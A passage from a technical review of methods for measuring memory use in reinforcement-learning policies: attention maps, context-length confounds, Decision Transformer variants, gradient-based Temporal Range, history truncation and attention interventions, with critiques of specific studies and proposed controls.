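The length of the window therefore limits how far back each attention layer can read directly, but not how long a policy can remember something. Information from further back can still reach the policy through an added memory, the clock, the agent's position or its recent movements. Designers sometimes build in a way to carry this information. Strauss and colleagues class both RATE and Memo, a 2025 method for training embodied agents, as hybrids of recurrent networks and transformers. The maze agents found their own ways to carry information in an ordinary environment.

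This creates problems for both attention maps and retraining comparisons. A map of the turning agent would show attention only to the last few views, so the agent would appear to have no long-term memory. A researcher who compared final returns at K = 3 and K = 64 might conclude that the task doesn't need memory, because the agent does nearly as well with the short window. Ni and colleagues' definition of memory length has a similar limitation. The turning policy depends only on its last three observations, so its memory length is 3 no matter how long ago the agent saw the cue.

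The short window slowed learning. The baseline with 5 tokens needed 1.38 million steps of experience to reach a mean return of 0.95, compared with 0.59 million for Memory Navigation. Only a pre-trained model that kept its full context learned faster than Memory Navigation. A comparison of final performance alone would not show these differences in learning speed.

The paper is labelled as work in progress, and these results are preliminary. The baseline's learning speed comes from three training runs, and the evidence for the two strategies is a collection of videos. The network was also a Transformer-XL, which stores and reuses activations from earlier steps, so it could have retained some information about the cue slightly beyond the nominal window. Forcing the agent to wait longer after it sees a circle would test the timing explanation. If the delay encodes which cue the agent saw, the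 agent should then choose the key.

### What else changes with the context length

Even without such hidden routes, two policies trained with different values of K usually differ in more than their access to the past. Most basically, they receive different amounts of training signal. A Decision Transformer predicts an action at every timestep in its window, so a batch of 16 windows contains 16 predictions when K = 1 and 480 when K = 30. Over the same number of updates, the policy with the longer window trains on 30 times as many predictions. Many of these are near-duplicates from overlapping windows, but they can still make each update less noisy.

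Some predictions are also more useful than others. In a window of 30, only the last position can attend to the full history, and the policy always acts from that position once an episode is under way. That position supplies only one thirtieth of the training loss, so a longer window can shift training towards predictions that the policy rarely has to make when it runs.

Changing the context length K can also change the learning-rate schedule. Bhargava and colleagues list an Atari setup in which the learning rate rises during a warm-up of 10,240 tokens, with batches of 16 windows. If the program counts one token per timestep, the warm-up lasts 640 updates when K = 1 but only 10 when K = 64. The later decay does not have this problem, because its listed length grows in proportion to K. A short warm-up can destabilise training, so a decline at long context lengths could come from the schedule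 rather than from the extra history.

Setting the context length K to 1 doesn't always remove information about the past. The single-step Decision Transformer still receives an encoding of how long the episode has lasted, a return-to-go that summarises all the rewards so far, and four stacked frames that add a little more history. A fair test of a policy without memory would have to remove these inputs or give them to a simpler network as well.

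When a policy trains on a fixed set of recordings, longer context windows can lead to overfitting because they make each example more distinctive and easier to memorise. An agent that keeps collecting new episodes has less opportunity to memorise them, so the best context length for training on recordings may not be the best for learning by trial and error. The best network depth, learning rate and training time may also differ between context lengths, and a policy will look worse if the researcher tuned these settings for a different context length.

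A better-controlled experiment would give every policy windows of the same length and use the attention mask to limit how far back each token can attend. All the policies would then make the same number of predictions per update and follow the same schedule. The researcher would still have to allow for network depth when setting the limit, because a mask that covers 5 timesteps lets one layer carry information forward by 4 timesteps and four layers carry it forward by 16.

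## Attention maps used to explain performance gaps

A difference between two policies' scores can have many causes, and researchers often use an attention map to choose among them. Suppose a policy with a 50-step window outperforms one with a 10-step window, and its map shows heavy weight on events 30 to 40 steps back. It is tempting to conclude that those events produced the improvement. To justify that conclusion, a researcher has to show four things:

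- The extra history contains information that is relevant to the task.
- The policy with the longer window depends on that information.
- Removing the information removes the gain.
- Nothing else that differs between the two policies accounts for the gain.

A policy can depend on old observations without benefiting from them, for example if it has learned to repeat old actions. If hiding those observations reduces the policy's performance advantage by only a tenth, most of that advantage comes from something else.

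If a policy scores lower with a longer context window because it attends to the extra history, masking that history should restore the lost performance. Other studies compare two designs and attribute the performance gap to the weaker one's attention pattern. If that explanation is correct, changing only that pattern should close the gap.

### A topic recommender for counsellors

*Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer* (Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, 2024) trains a Decision Transformer to suggest what a counsellor should discuss next. Each timestep is a pair of turns from a session transcript. The state encodes the text, the action is one of eight topics, and the reward estimates how well counsellor and patient are working together. The reward has four versions: an overall score and separate scores for task, bond and goal.

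The researchers trained models with windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turn-pairs and found that 15 worked best for most versions of the reward. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual topics in held-out transcripts, averaged over five runs. Three of the four versions gave these results:

| Reward | 5 turn-pairs | 15 turn-pairs | 20 turn-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.346 | 0.403 | 0.361 |
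| Bond | 0.284 | 0.359 | 0.335 |
| Goal | 0.278 | 0.348 | 0.375 |

They also plotted the last layer's attention, summed for each timestep, and found that it generally focused on earlier positions. They suggest that this, together with the better results at 15, could mean that some starting point in the context is key to the model's predictions.

A 20-pair window contains everything in a 15-pair window, so useful early information can't explain why the longer window did worse, even though the opening of a conversation may well be relevant to what comes next. The five extra pairs would have to distract the model or make it harder to train. The early positions in the two windows also refer to different turns. A 15-pair window starts 14 pairs back, which is the sixth position in a 20-pair window, so if the 20-pair model relied on those turns, its attention should peak there.

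The early focus may even come from how the map adds up attention. If the totals include attention from every position, the causal mask raises the totals for early tokens, as in the Key-to-Door map. With 20 tokens and even attention, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, and the last receives 0.05.

Gunal and colleagues didn't hide any history from a trained model, so they have no evidence that it depends on the early turns. Hiding the oldest five pairs from the 20-pair model would test this directly. If those pairs were distracting it, the model's overall score should rise from 0.361 towards 0.403. Differences in training could also explain the gap, which is small and reverses for the goal reward. The researchers don't report how much the five runs varied.

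The measure also rewards agreement with what the counsellor did, whether or not that helped the patient. However, the researchers say only that an early position could "potentially" matter, and they propose adjusting the window dynamically in future work. Their model also has one head per layer, so the map doesn't leave out any heads in the last layer.

### Attention that looks too broad

In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a Decision Transformer with a context window of K = 20 timesteps on recordings of the hopper robot and plotted its first-layer attention. The attention was spread across the whole window, with less on the return-to-go tokens. They argued that this pattern is wrong for a Markov decision process, where attention should stay on recent timesteps.

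To find the source of the broad pattern, Kim and colleagues trained a second network that learned one table of attention weights and used it for every input, instead of computing weights from queries and keys. Almost all the weight in the table ended up near the diagonal, on recent tokens, and the network scored much higher than the Decision Transformer. They concluded that the broad pattern was an artefact of computing weights from queries and keys.

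Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution. Each layer combines a token with the five before it, using fixed learned weights that differ between returns-to-go, states and actions. Three layers can carry information forward by 15 tokens, or five timesteps. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision ConvFormer scored 92.5 on the hopper recordings and the Decision Transformer scored 68.4. On eight Atari games, it averaged 86.2 with a window of 8 timesteps, while the Decision Transformer averaged 62.2 with a window of 30 or 50. A hybrid with the long window and attention in its last layer averaged 94.7.

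An obvious objection is that a shorter window would also have forced the Decision Transformer to attend locally. Kim and colleagues tested this with two sets of recordings per robot and five training runs:

| Robot | Decision Transformer, K = 20 | K = 8 | K = 2 | Decision ConvFormer, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Walker | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

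This is their best reply, because it shows that Decision ConvFormer's advantage doesn't come only from ignoring old timesteps. But it also counts against part of their diagnosis. With K = 2, the Decision Transformer can't attend to distant timesteps, yet its hopper score falls, so attention to those timesteps can't be the main thing limiting its performance.

Kim and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the new model's simplicity matters at least as much as its short reach. With K = 20, a filter covering 30 tokens scored 93.5 on the hopper and one covering 6 tokens scored 94.2. The longer filter may have learned small weights for old tokens, but the model evidently didn't need a built-in limit on its reach. The convolutions also have only 8,000 parameters, compared with 198,000 for the attention they replace. Kim and colleagues argue that the Decision Transformer is too complex for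 these tasks, and they show that their model performs better with target returns beyond those in the recordings. A simpler network could have this advantage whatever the old attention map looked like.

The size of the advantage also depends on the length of each token's vector, which the attention map does not show. On the hopper task, Decision ConvFormer led by 6.6 points when each vector had 128 entries and by 24.1 points when it had 256.

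In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced all the returns-to-go, past states or actions with zeros while the trained policies ran. The Decision Transformer, which had the broad attention map, lost only a little of its hopper score in each case. Decision ConvFormer, which had the local filter, lost more than 40% of its score without returns-to-go or past states, and nothing without actions. Zeros may be unlike any input the policies received in training, so the exact drops are hard to interpret, but broad attention clearly didn't mean strong dependence on history.

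Janner reported a Markovian attention pattern in the Trajectory Transformer, also on the hopper. This is a counterexample to the claim about queries and keys, because it shows that ordinary attention can learn a local pattern, at least in a model that predicts states as well as actions.

### Why a better score is weak evidence

A better score after a redesign is weaker evidence that the original attention pattern hurt performance when something else could explain the improvement. Most redesigns change several things at once. A model with fewer parameters may overfit less, and fixed attention weights may make training easier. Researchers may also tune their own design more carefully than the one it replaces.

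Redesigns based on very different diagnoses can succeed on the same task. In *Mental Accounts for Actions*, Aref and Mandayam (2025) argued that the attention in an Online Decision Transformer lacks an explicit memory of how well past actions turned out. They kept a running score for each type of action, which fades by 5% per step and changes with the rewards that follow the action. A small multiple of this score raises or lowers attention to the corresponding action tokens.

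Aref and Mandayam's method, which makes more use of past actions, raised the average return on the hopper by 7% over three training runs. On the walker it doubled the return, but the results also became much more variable. They didn't use an attention map as evidence. Decision ConvFormer did better on the same hopper recordings with a policy that didn't have to use past actions. The studies used different baselines and training procedures, so both methods may work, but the better scores don't show how much a hopper policy should attend to its past actions.

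Like Decision ConvFormer, *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from the observation that the Decision Transformer's attention is too uniform, but it changes the training objective instead. On the walker, the new model's layers attended to different tokens. The model also did worse with a single head, which the researchers take as a sign that it uses multiple heads well. Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit from adding heads to an ordinary Decision Transformer on this collection of robot tasks, which fits the idea that the ordinary model underuses them. Still, the new objective could have affected attention and scores separately, so the more varied attention may not have caused any improvement.

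Switching off the suspected heads is a more direct test. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied Decision Transformers that started from GPT-2's parameters, like the pre-trained networks in Takagi's experiments. Some heads put nearly all their weight on the latest token, which is the current state when the policy chooses an action. The researchers traced this to the product A of a head's query and key matrices. Before scaling, the attention score between tokens with vectors x and y is

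xAyᵀ

Zhao and colleagues call a head a Markov head if the diagonal entries of its matrix A are positive and much larger than the others. In such a head, a token tends to have a far higher score with itself than with any other token, even when the vectors are random. On the hopper task, they zeroed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. In the first layer, the three Markov heads had the largest effects.

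This is good evidence that the heads matter for actions on the hopper. Zhao and colleagues also use the heads to explain why the pre-trained network does worse than a randomly initialised one in mazes, where they expect older timesteps to help. Their main evidence is another redesign, which learns how much weight to give each head and considerably narrows the gap. But learned head weights could help for other reasons. A stricter test would reset only the Markov heads' query and key matrices before training on the maze, which should close the gap if those heads caused it.

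### Windows and Gaussian weightings in UniZero

UniZero is an agent that plans with a transformer world model. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, argued that standard attention spreads weight too evenly over past tokens, so an agent with little data struggles to find the few that matter. They tried two changes. One gives each head a window of learned length and masks everything older. The other adds a Gaussian term to the attention score of a token d positions back:

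−(d − μ)² / (2σ²)

Each head learns its own μ and σ, starting from 6 and 1. At these starting values, the term is 0 for the token six positions back, −0.5 for its neighbours and −18 for the current token. Each timestep has two tokens, so the head initially attends mainly to the timestep three steps back.

They trained agents on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1:

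| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| UniZero | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| With Gaussian weighting | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| With learned windows | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| With both | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| MuZero | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The Gaussian version's mean is 77% higher than UniZero's. About 40% of the gain comes from two games, James Bond and Krull. The mean is still well below that of MuZero, UniZero's predecessor, which uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

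Maps of the original UniZero's attention appear in an earlier bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Attention Mechanisms in Transformers for Data-Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (De Dios Allegue, 2025), but not in *Learning to Focus*. In Pong, the standard agent's attention forms a wide diagonal band that favours recent tokens. The training window is only 10 timesteps, or 20 tokens, so perfectly even attention would still put 5% of the weight on each token. The agent needs some history because it sees one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show how the ball is moving.

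The Gaussian term adds almost no parameters or computation, so a difference in network size can't explain the gain. Varying the Gaussian's initial width gives the best support for the diagnosis. When σ started at 3 instead of 1, the Pong score fell from −7.9 to −15.1, close to the standard agent's −14.5. Scores in James Bond and Ms. Pac-Man also fell to about the standard agent's level. Narrow attention therefore seems to matter in these games.

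It is less clear that the heads need to focus on the right moments. In Pong, starting μ at 2, 6 or 10 gave scores of −6.9, −7.9 and −10.5, all better than standard attention. De Dios Allegue and colleagues report that μ stayed close to 6 when it started there, which they say matches how far back Pong's dependencies reach. But in the thesis, μ started at 2 and settled below that. The learned values seem to depend on the starting point at least as much as on the game. The Gaussian term may also help by giving each head a token's distance directly, which the standard agent has to infer from position encodings.

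De Dios Allegue and colleagues think the learned windows did badly because they cut off useful information. Results in the thesis suggest that a hard cutoff isn't always harmful. A fixed two-token window raised the Pong score to −9.4, and a ten-token window doubled the score in BankHeist, where Gaussian weighting made little difference. In the later study, the learned windows in Pong became very short in some heads and very long in others, so the problem may be learning their length. The thesis results also need caution because De Dios Allegue reported the best settings for each game. Of the eight comparisons with standard attention, only the fixed window in Pong (p = 0.0008) would remain significant after a simple correction for multiple tests.

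The researchers attribute the failed combination to the hard window cutting off the tails of the Gaussian. At the start of training, however, the window cut off almost nothing. It ended 10 tokens back, and the Gaussian term for the first token beyond it was −12.5, which multiplies that token's weight relative to the token six back by about four millionths. The explanation works only if the windows shrank or the Gaussians widened considerably during training.

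### Attention sinks in ReLIC

In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to find small objects in unfamiliar houses. The policy's context includes observations from earlier episodes in the same house, reaching 64,000 steps in the longest experiments. The researchers placed objects at random, so the robot can't rely on where people usually keep them.

The evidence that the policy benefits from this history is strong. Its success rate rose from 23% to 43% over 15 episodes in a new house. A policy with the same design and training, but with a mask that blocked attention to earlier episodes, didn't improve with experience. This comparison comes close to meeting all four requirements, although it uses a separately trained policy.

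Elawady and colleagues also made a more specific claim about attention. They argued that when a robot has just started exploring and has seen nothing useful, its heads must still attend to something, which adds noise. Their remedy, Sink KV, adds a learned key and value to each attention layer, which gives heads somewhere else to put their weight. In the simplest version, both are zero, and the weight on a token with score s becomes

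eˢ / (1 + sum of eˢ over all tokens)

Without the sink, three tokens with scores of −3 would each get a third of the attention weight. With it, each gets 0.04 and the sink gets 0.87. Because the sink's value is zero, the head's output is close to zero. A near-zero output is harder to produce in longer contexts. With 4,096 tokens, the length used in most of the training, the scores, if equal, would have to be below −8.3 for the sink to take more than half the weight, so the network has to learn to use the sink.

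In a test with smaller houses, the policy with Sink KV reached a 90% success rate after 200 million training steps. The policy without a sink was below 40% at that point and reached 64% after 300 million steps, so at least part of the gap arose because it learned more slowly.

The trained policy's attention maps fit the researchers' explanation. Some heads attended only to the current episode, others attended to earlier ones, and others put all their weight on the sink. One head did this throughout the first episode, then shifted to observations in later episodes. When the researchers changed the target object in the final observation, another head attended to places where the robot had seen objects of that type.

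In one control, a sink with a zero key and value did about as well as the learned one, so the benefit doesn't depend on information stored in the sink. The learned version adds less than 0.05% more parameters. The sink was important in Miniworld, another visual task, but made little difference in Darkroom, a simple grid world. Elawady and colleagues think that sinks matter more when observations are visually rich.

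These controls are strong evidence that letting heads ignore the context helps the policy learn. They don't show that noise from uninformative early observations was the original problem, because the researchers didn't publish maps of the policy without a sink. Being able to turn a head off might make training more stable for other reasons. Training the policy without a sink while masking the uninformative early observations could test this. If noise from those observations was slowing learning, the masked policy should learn almost as fast as the policy with Sink KV.

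## Measuring dependence on the past with gradients and truncated histories

Attention weights show where a head reads from, while gradients and test-time truncation measure how much a policy depends on its history. A gradient measures how the policy's output responds to a very small change in one past observation. Truncation removes old observations completely and measures the effect on the return. Both methods test the whole network, so they include the value vectors, feed-forward layers and indirect routes that an attention map leaves out.

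### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce a policy's gradients to a single number of timesteps. Suppose a policy reads observations x₁ to x_T and produces an output y at each step, such as a score for every action. The Jacobian J of output y_s with respect to an earlier observation x_t is a table of derivatives, one for each pair of output and input numbers. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how strongly that observation affects that output. An observation can affect every later output in the window, so they average the norms over those outputs:

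w_t = (‖J_{t+1,t}‖ + … + ‖J_{T,t}‖) / (T − t)

Temporal Range is the average distance of the observations from the end of the window, weighted by w:

Σ w_t (T − t) / Σ w_t

If a policy's influence weights are 0.6 at a lag of 1 step, 0.3 at 2 steps and 0.1 at 10 steps, its Temporal Range is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2. A policy with weights of 0.8 at 2 steps and 0.2 at 3 steps also gets 2.2, although it uses nothing older than 3 steps. A low Temporal Range can therefore hide a distant cue that decides the action. The full profile of weights, also plotted in the paper, would distinguish the two policies.

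For linear functions with one final output, they prove that this formula is the only one that meets two requirements. A function that depends only on the observation k steps back must score k. A combination of functions that use different timesteps must receive the average of their scores, weighted by each function's size. Policies aren't linear, so the researchers apply the formula to a policy's derivatives in the situations that arise when it runs.

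The Temporal Range formula leaves out the effect of the current observation on the current action. If 99% of the influence on an action comes from the current observation and 1% from the observation 10 steps back, the Temporal Range for that action is 10, the same as if the policy relied entirely on the old observation. Temporal Range therefore measures the average age of the past information, not how much the policy relies on it. An unnormalised version keeps the size of each past observation's influence, but its value changes with the units of the output.

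### Tasks with known lags

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three recurrent networks (an LSTM, a GRU and a newer design called LEM) and one state-space model, LinOSS, which updates its memory with mostly linear equations. They didn't test a transformer. All the policies learned by trial and error.

In the Copy-k tasks, the agent must output the observation from exactly k steps ago. The researchers also truncated the trained policies' histories. At every step they rebuilt the network's memory from only the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 observations, and recorded which length gave the best return:

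| k | Temporal Range, GRU | Temporal Range, LEM | Shortest tested history containing the answer | Best history length, all four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 2 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 4 | 4, 8 or 16 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 16 | 16 |

Temporal Range generally rises with the lag k, but it is far too high for short lags. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute overestimates for LEM and LinOSS to slowly fading memory, but the formula itself probably contributes more. It measures each observation's distance from the end of the window, even when the output that the observation affected came long before the end. In the 32-step window they list for these calculations, a policy that copies perfectly would score 7.7 for k = 1, 11.5 for k = 3, 13.9 for k = 5 and 18.4 for k = 10. The proof that a lag of k gives a score of k covers a single final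 output, while the experiments average over many outputs.

When the largest norm for each observation was used instead of the average, nearly all the scores fell between 15 and 20, whatever the task. The formula predicts such scores for short lags, since a policy that uses every observation equally strongly one step later would score 16.

Many of the policies in the Copy tasks were also poor at copying. With k = 10, the four networks' normalised returns ranged from 0.41 to 0.52 out of 1. In such cases, the gradients show what a half-successful policy used, which may differ from what the task requires.

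Truncation identifies the known lags more reliably. With k = 5, all four networks did best with 8 observations, the shortest tested history that contained the answer. They often did worse with longer histories, even though these also contained it. The GRU scored 1.000 with 8 observations but averaged 0.35 over all the lengths, so its scores with 16, 32 and 64 can't all have been close to 1.

### CartPole and the effect of unfamiliar inputs

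In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can see everything it needs. In the stateless version it can't see positions and has to infer them from earlier observations. The results for each network were:

| Network | Temporal Range, CartPole | Temporal Range, positions hidden | Best history length, CartPole | Best history length, positions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.9 | 4.4 | 1 | 8 |
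| LSTM | 9.6 | 13.7 | 1 | 16 |
| LEM | 9.9 | 12.5 | 4 | 8 |
| LinOSS | 12.4 | 12.5 | 64 | 16 |

These values come from the paper's tables. One passage in the text gives a Temporal Range of about 3 for LEM and 1 for the GRU on ordinary CartPole, but a later passage matches the tables. By the table values, the abstract's claim that Temporal Range stays small in fully observed control holds only for the GRU. Hiding the positions clearly raised Temporal Range for three of the networks and barely changed it for LinOSS.

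The GRU's 1.9 is puzzling for a different reason. With a 32-step window, the formula gives at least 7.7 for any policy that responds to its past in the same way throughout the window. The GRU must have been much more sensitive near the end of the window, or the program must have computed something slightly different from the published formula.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take the scores of about 10 to mean that LEM and the LSTM rely on a longer history than CartPole requires. The truncation results don't support this for the LSTM, which did best with a single observation. Its gradients may reach back ten steps only because the formula doesn't account for how weak they are compared with the effect of the current observation.

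They also warn that cutting the history to one observation hurts performance even in CartPole, where one observation contains everything the agent needs. They think this is probably because a policy trained with a full history has adapted to using the previous observation, and truncation gives it inputs unlike those in training. During training, a recurrent network has a nearly empty memory only at the start of an episode, when the pole is close to upright, so it has not learned to handle an empty memory when the pole is already falling. The warning must apply mainly to LEM and LinOSS, since the GRU and the LSTM did best with one observation.

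A drop in return after truncation can mean that the policy needed the missing information, or that it couldn't handle a shortened history. Training a separate policy on short histories would help distinguish these, although retraining comparisons have their own problems. Another check is to keep the history at its normal length but replace the old observations with ones from a different episode.

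Truncation can also improve a policy. The researchers calculated Temporal Range with a small LEM network and used it to choose a history length for a larger one. On Copy-10 this gave 18 observations, and the larger network's score rose from 0.561 with its full history to 0.979. With half as many observations, too few to contain the answer, the score fell to 0.052. Old information in the network's memory may have been interfering with the copying. However, the full-history score is from the end of training, and if it includes random exploratory actions, they would account for part of the difference.

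### Shorter windows in the Online Decision Transformer

Zheng and colleagues' Online Decision Transformer was trained with 20 timesteps of history, but before any fine-tuning it did best with fewer at test time for seven of the ten datasets. The best history length was 1 timestep for four datasets, 5 for three and 20 for the other three. For the half-cheetah, it was 5 timesteps with one dataset and 1 with the other, so the best length doesn't depend on the robot alone.

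After fine-tuning, a history length of 5 worked best for every task except the ant, where 1 worked best. On one set of ant recordings, Zheng and colleagues found that a length of 1 beat 5 for several learning rates and other training settings, averaged over ten training runs. A policy with a 20-step window can evidently work without most of that window at test time, and sometimes work better.

Unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem here than for the recurrent networks, because a Decision Transformer's training includes predictions from a single timestep, often in the middle of an episode. But Zheng and colleagues tuned the history length together with other settings for high return, and they don't report how much return each robot lost at the other lengths. Their chosen lengths therefore don't measure how strongly the policies depended on their history.

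### Applying Temporal Range to a transformer

A transformer policy is differentiable, so a researcher could use backpropagation to compute the Jacobian of each output with respect to each observation in the policy's context window. These Jacobians would account for every route through the network, including those through intermediate tokens.

A Decision Transformer's input also contains past actions and returns-to-go, which the published metric doesn't cover. Combining them with observations in one score would make the score depend on the units of each. Zheng and colleagues start the hopper with a return-to-go of 3,600, so a one-unit change in it is negligible, while a one-unit change in a joint angle is very large. A separate profile for each type of token would avoid this problem. Discrete actions can't be changed by small amounts, so a researcher would have to take gradients with respect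 to their embedding vectors.

Temporal Range can be misleading when comparing context lengths. If a single output responds equally to all past observations, Temporal Range is 10 in a window of 20 timesteps and 25 in a window of 50. A policy that is weakly and evenly sensitive to everything in its window would therefore seem to have a longer memory whenever the window grew. Researchers would need to report the size of the influence as well as its average age.

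Gradients would also miss the strategies that Strauss and colleagues found, in which an agent stores information about a cue in its movements. Once the observation of the cue has left the window, the gradient with respect to that observation is exactly zero, although the agent's choice still depends on it.

When a policy's gradients are unavailable, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring that instead. But in their CartPole results, four networks trained on the same task had scores from 1.9 to 12.4, so the substitute's score is weak evidence about the original policy's memory.

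### Limits of gradients

A gradient describes very small changes, but the cues in memory tasks usually differ by a large step. Suppose a sign has the value c = 1 for left and −1 for right, and a policy turns left with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−10c))

When the sign says left, this probability is 0.99995, and its derivative with respect to c is only 0.0005. Reversing the sign changes the probability to 0.00005. The action depends almost completely on the sign, yet the gradient is close to zero because the probability is already close to 1. The score before the exponential, 10c, has a derivative of 10. Temporal Range allows either scores or probabilities as the output, and this choice could change which timesteps appear important.

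The method of calculation also matters. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four ways of measuring which parts of the screen affect an agent. One uses plain gradients, another averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and a third changes the image and measures the response. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards layer by layer to divide the output among the inputs. The comparison covers 50 agents trained on three versions of Pong with two balls.

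All four methods agreed on which ball mattered more in each version, but relevance propagation gave the agent's score display considerably less importance than the other three did. A broad preference can therefore be reliable even when the importance of one object depends on the method. The importance of individual timesteps may also depend on the method.

*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) estimates the mutual information between an agent's history and its current action, which measures how much knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the action. The method uses only observations of the agent's normal behaviour, without gradients. The estimate gives a lower bound on the memory any agent would need to behave the same way. It is the same for every network that produces this behaviour, so it can't show whether the information travelled through a particular attention head.

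### Comparing gradients with attention weights

Direct comparisons of gradients and attention over time in transformer agents appear to be rare. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows attention weights alongside gradient-based Grad-CAM maps, but doesn't measure how well the two agree about past timesteps. Its agent uses an inner transformer to process each image and an outer one to combine the last four. In the outer transformer, the current observation usually has the highest attention weight. The researchers conclude that the agent captures important temporal information, but a high weight on the present is weak evidence for this.

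*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) checks attention within an image more closely, by blurring one small part of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's action probabilities and value estimate change. In the paper's example, the sensitive areas correspond well to the attention map, and both follow the path the agent is about to take. An agent without attention was more sensitive to the area directly in front of it and to the score.

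This is encouraging for spatial maps, but it may not carry over to attention over time, where successive observations are often redundant. In Jain and Wallace's text classifiers, agreement between attention and gradients also varied greatly from task to task. A comparison for transformer policies would need to rank past timesteps by both measures for the same decisions, over many episodes, and then truncate or otherwise change the history to see which ranking better predicts the agent's behaviour.

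### Paired tasks in POPGym Arcade

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten simple video games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. In Navigator, for example, the agent can always see a treasure and the explosives around it in the full version, but sees them only at the first step in the partial version. Both versions have the same rules, rewards and actions, so a difference in performance should come from what the agent can see.

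Two tools compare returns, and two use gradients. The Observability Gap is an agent's return in the fully observable version of a task minus its return in the partially observable version. Memory Bias is the return of an agent with memory minus that of an agent without it, both in the fully observable version, where memory isn't necessary. The first gradient tool maps the pixels in past frames that affect the current estimates of action values. The second, Recall Density, calculates each frame's share of the total gradient in an episode and averages these shares over many episodes, so the result doesn't depend on one convenient example.

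The study covers seven kinds of memory, including a transformer. Its returns illustrate how the first two tools work together:

| Task | Transformer, full view | Transformer, partial view | No memory, full view | Observability Gap | Memory Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (hard) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Navigator (easy) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| BattleShip (easy) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −0.50 |

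On BattleShip, the transformer plays badly even when it can see everything, so hiding information can't lower its returns much. This makes the gap smallest there, so the small gap isn't evidence of good memory. On Navigator, the transformer plays well with a full view and badly without one, which points to a failure of memory. The researchers note that their training setup puts the transformer at a disadvantage on tasks that need a long memory, so these returns aren't a fair measure of transformers in general.

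Returns alone can also hide differences between kinds of memory. Two recurrent designs had almost the same average return on the partial versions, 0.469 and 0.471. The first had a gap 0.090 smaller and a bias 0.091 more negative, so it coped better with hidden information but was worse at the games themselves.

Memory Bias was negative on average for every kind of memory, which the researchers attribute to a drawback of adding memory. Tetris has a large effect on this average. The best recurrent model, the LRU, did worse at Tetris than the agent without memory, by about 0.65 on average, but its raw returns on the other nine games were about 0.02 higher.

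### When irrelevant history changes the action

In the fully observable games, the best possible return depends only on the current state, and a connection that bypasses the memory lets each agent ignore its history. Wang and colleagues still found that the first two thirds of an episode accounted for a substantial share of the gradient for every kind of memory, including the transformer. They call this value smearing.

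The share can exaggerate the effect. In a 100-step episode, if each of the 99 earlier frames has one hundredth of the current frame's influence, together they make up about half of the total. An agent's value estimates can also legitimately depend on the past, because if its future actions depend on what it remembers, so does its return. The researchers trained one LRU agent to predict only the immediate reward in CartPole, which removes this reason, and the smearing remained.

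They then changed the history to test whether this sensitivity affected behaviour. In recorded CartPole episodes, they added noise to a single frame and let the LRU continue. Even 50 or 100 steps later, the corrupted frame could still change which action the agent preferred. They call this recurrent state contamination, because the network carries the effect of the bad frame forward in its memory.

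Noise produces images the agent has never seen, so the disruption could come from the part of the network that processes images. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the first few observations of an episode, so each frame was normal and only the order was wrong. This also disturbed later decisions, including in a CartPole example that uses the transformer, so the problem isn't limited to recurrent networks. A recurrent memory has no fixed point at which the shuffled frames stop affecting it, but a transformer that recomputes a fixed window at each step should recover once they have left the window, unless its actions in the meantime have led it somewhere new.

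Like truncation, shuffling gives the agent a history that can't occur in normal play. It shows that irrelevant observations can change an action when the history is disturbed, but the agent may still play well when its history is normal. These results suggest that a longer window could hurt by exposing the policy to more irrelevant frames. A researcher could test this by applying the same disturbance to transformers with different context lengths and comparing how often their actions change.

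## Interventions on attention in trained policies

Shuffling old frames can show that a policy's action depends on its history, but not which part of the network carries that information. Interventions can help find that part by changing something inside the network, such as a single attention weight or a head's output, and recomputing everything that depends on it.

### Kinds of edit

Suppose a head reads three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their value vectors are the single numbers 4, 1 and 1. The first token is a sign pointing left. If the sign pointed right, its value would be −4. The edits have these effects on the head's output:

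| Edit | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| Mask the sign's score | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 4, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Zero the sign's value | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
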